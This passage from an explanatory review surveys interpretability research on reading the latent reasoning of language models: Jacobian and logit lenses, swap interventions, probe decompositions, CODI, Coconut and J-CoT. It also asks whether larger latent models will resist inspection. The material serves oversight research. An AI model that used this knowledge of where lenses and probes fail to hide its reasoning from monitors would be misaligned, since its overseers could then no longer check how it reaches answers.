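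The "spider" direction might have contained some information about the number 8, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers' directions at different layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model used that concept to work out the answer. But the researchers had first checked that the lens showed each intermediate concept, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often such concepts are readable in ordinary questions.

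In another experiment, on 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a linear probe direction for the intermediate concept from average hidden vectors, then split it into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The first part had only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions fixed. Most of what a probe uses to identify a concept may therefore have little effect on the answer.

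Gurnee and colleagues also found concepts that the lens could read but the model didn't seem to need, and one that the model used but the lens couldn't read. They swapped the language name for passages in a known language, and the line length for passages with a fixed width:

| Task | Can the lens read the relevant fact? | Does swapping it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
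| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage in the same language | Yes | Almost never |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Almost never |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Break a new line at the right width | Almost never | No |

The model must have some representation of the line's length to break the next line in the right place. The lens doesn't show this representation during that task, so a blank reading doesn't prove that the information is missing. In the language tasks, the same readable word affected some outputs and not others. Researchers therefore have to test for each task whether a readable step affects the output.

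Neel Nanda, a co-author of the guide to activation patching, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. His commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepts that the lens finds something significant. But he warns against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations of the results, including the comparison with a "global workspace", a theory of how the brain shares information between processes. The intermediate-step results don't depend on that comparison.

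### Using the new lens on latent thoughts

*The Weight of Silence* applied the Jacobian lens to a chess model with four latent thoughts. It used the layers where the lens had first recovered real content from written chess reasoning. At the latent thoughts, the lens output from those layers was close to noise and looked similar regardless of the board position. Replacing the thoughts also had almost no effect on whether the model played legal moves.

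The study attributes the noise to the thoughts rather than the lens. The noise alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a lens that works on written words may not work on vectors of a different kind. The study's other checks provide better support. For example, it reports that the vectors themselves had collapsed into nearly the same pattern for every board.

The way researchers fit the lens can also affect what it finds. Suppose a direction raises the score for "seven" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it even though it changes the score in every context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method favours directions with consistent effects, and that changing a task to make a feature less consistent changes the lens's response as predicted. *Short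 Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that the readings mostly reflect a few concepts that the model may express soon. A latent model may never write down its subtotals, so a lens fitted to ordinary text could give them weak scores.

Researchers could fit the lens to a model's latent positions instead, but the results would need a control. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a lens fitted to the base version of Olmo, a 7-billion-parameter model, to compare later versions without refitting it. The paper checks how the choice of decoder after the lens affects the rankings, and does not treat the readings as evidence that a model uses the decoded information. In an informal attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The Jacobian lens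 may therefore add little for GPT-2, which researchers have used for most of their work on latent thoughts.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, tends to show the final answer early and miss the intermediate steps. In an earlier result on the Llama version of CODI, a tuned lens seemed to show final answers in the odd-numbered thoughts, where the logit lens showed none. Some of those answers may therefore come from how the lens was trained.

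*J-CoT* (2026) uses the new lens's directions in the reasoning itself. Between cycles, the model passes on a set of coefficients for words in its vocabulary instead of an unrestricted hidden vector. In Carmen's puzzle problem, for example, the coefficients for 30 and 40 might be high. On mathematical, scientific, coding and path-finding tasks, one version matched or beat the best latent method in the comparison on every benchmark, and a trained version did even better.

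This design makes it much easier to read what passes from one cycle to the next, but a word's coefficient doesn't show how the model uses that word. To test this, a researcher could move the coefficient from "30" to "35" and check whether the answer changes from 70 to 75. The format also restricts what a thought can hold. Barez and colleagues point out that the Jacobian lens works mainly with single tokens, and ProsQA's invented names have several tokens each. In Claude, a few lens directions never explained more than 10% of a vector's variance. *J-CoT*'s accuracy suggests that models can do without much of the rest of the vector between cycles, but Coconut or CODI models may not reason in the same way.

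### Whether larger latent models will be harder to read

The researchers who decoded subtotals in the Llama version of CODI expect that larger latent models, trained on broader tasks, may be harder to interpret. Their model learned to reason in words and in vectors at the same time, which may have made the two kinds of reasoning similar. A model that learned latent reasoning only through reinforcement learning, with rewards for good answers and no written examples, might develop representations that the logit lens can't decode.

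Results from small models suggest that interventions may still work on a model trained without written steps, even if the lens can't read its states, at least if researchers know enough about the task to predict what each intervention should do. When Liang and Pan removed both CODI's matching loss and its training on written steps, the late states became unreadable. Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck model learned only from answers, but they still recovered much of its search by transplanting thoughts and changing links.

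One online essay suggests the opposite, that written reasoning will become less reliable as models grow and latent thoughts might then be easier to interpret. A latent thought may compress a whole sentence into one vector, so an interpreter would have one object to decode instead of many tokens that influence each other. The essay's author thinks there is about an 80% chance that the main claim is false. A reader objected that latent models may not compress their thoughts at all.

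The evidence so far favours the objection. Coconut's training doesn't require a thought to contain the sentence it replaced. In CODI, several thoughts can hold copies of one state, while others have no readable content. Compression could also make thoughts harder to read if it packs several ideas into one vector. The argument may work better for designs such as *J-CoT*, which restrict the form of each thought.

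The results from Claude show that researchers can find intermediate steps in large models, but these models learned from text and normally express their reasoning in words. The Jacobian lens depends on a link between internal vectors and possible future words. Training a model in latent reasoning might preserve or weaken that link, and we can't tell which from the fact that swap rates were higher in Sonnet and Opus than in Haiku.

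To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to use the same training method on models of several sizes and make the puzzles harder as the models grow. A larger model usually has more layers and can solve more of the puzzle before its first latent thought, so its thoughts may look empty only because the puzzle was too easy. ProsQA is already too easy, because even a fine-tuned GPT-2 can answer it without latent thoughts.

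Each model size also needs its own baseline. Aswal and colleagues decoded far more correct subtotals from Llama than from GPT-2 when neither had any task training, so a larger latent model could have a much higher hit rate than a smaller one even if training on latent thoughts had added nothing.
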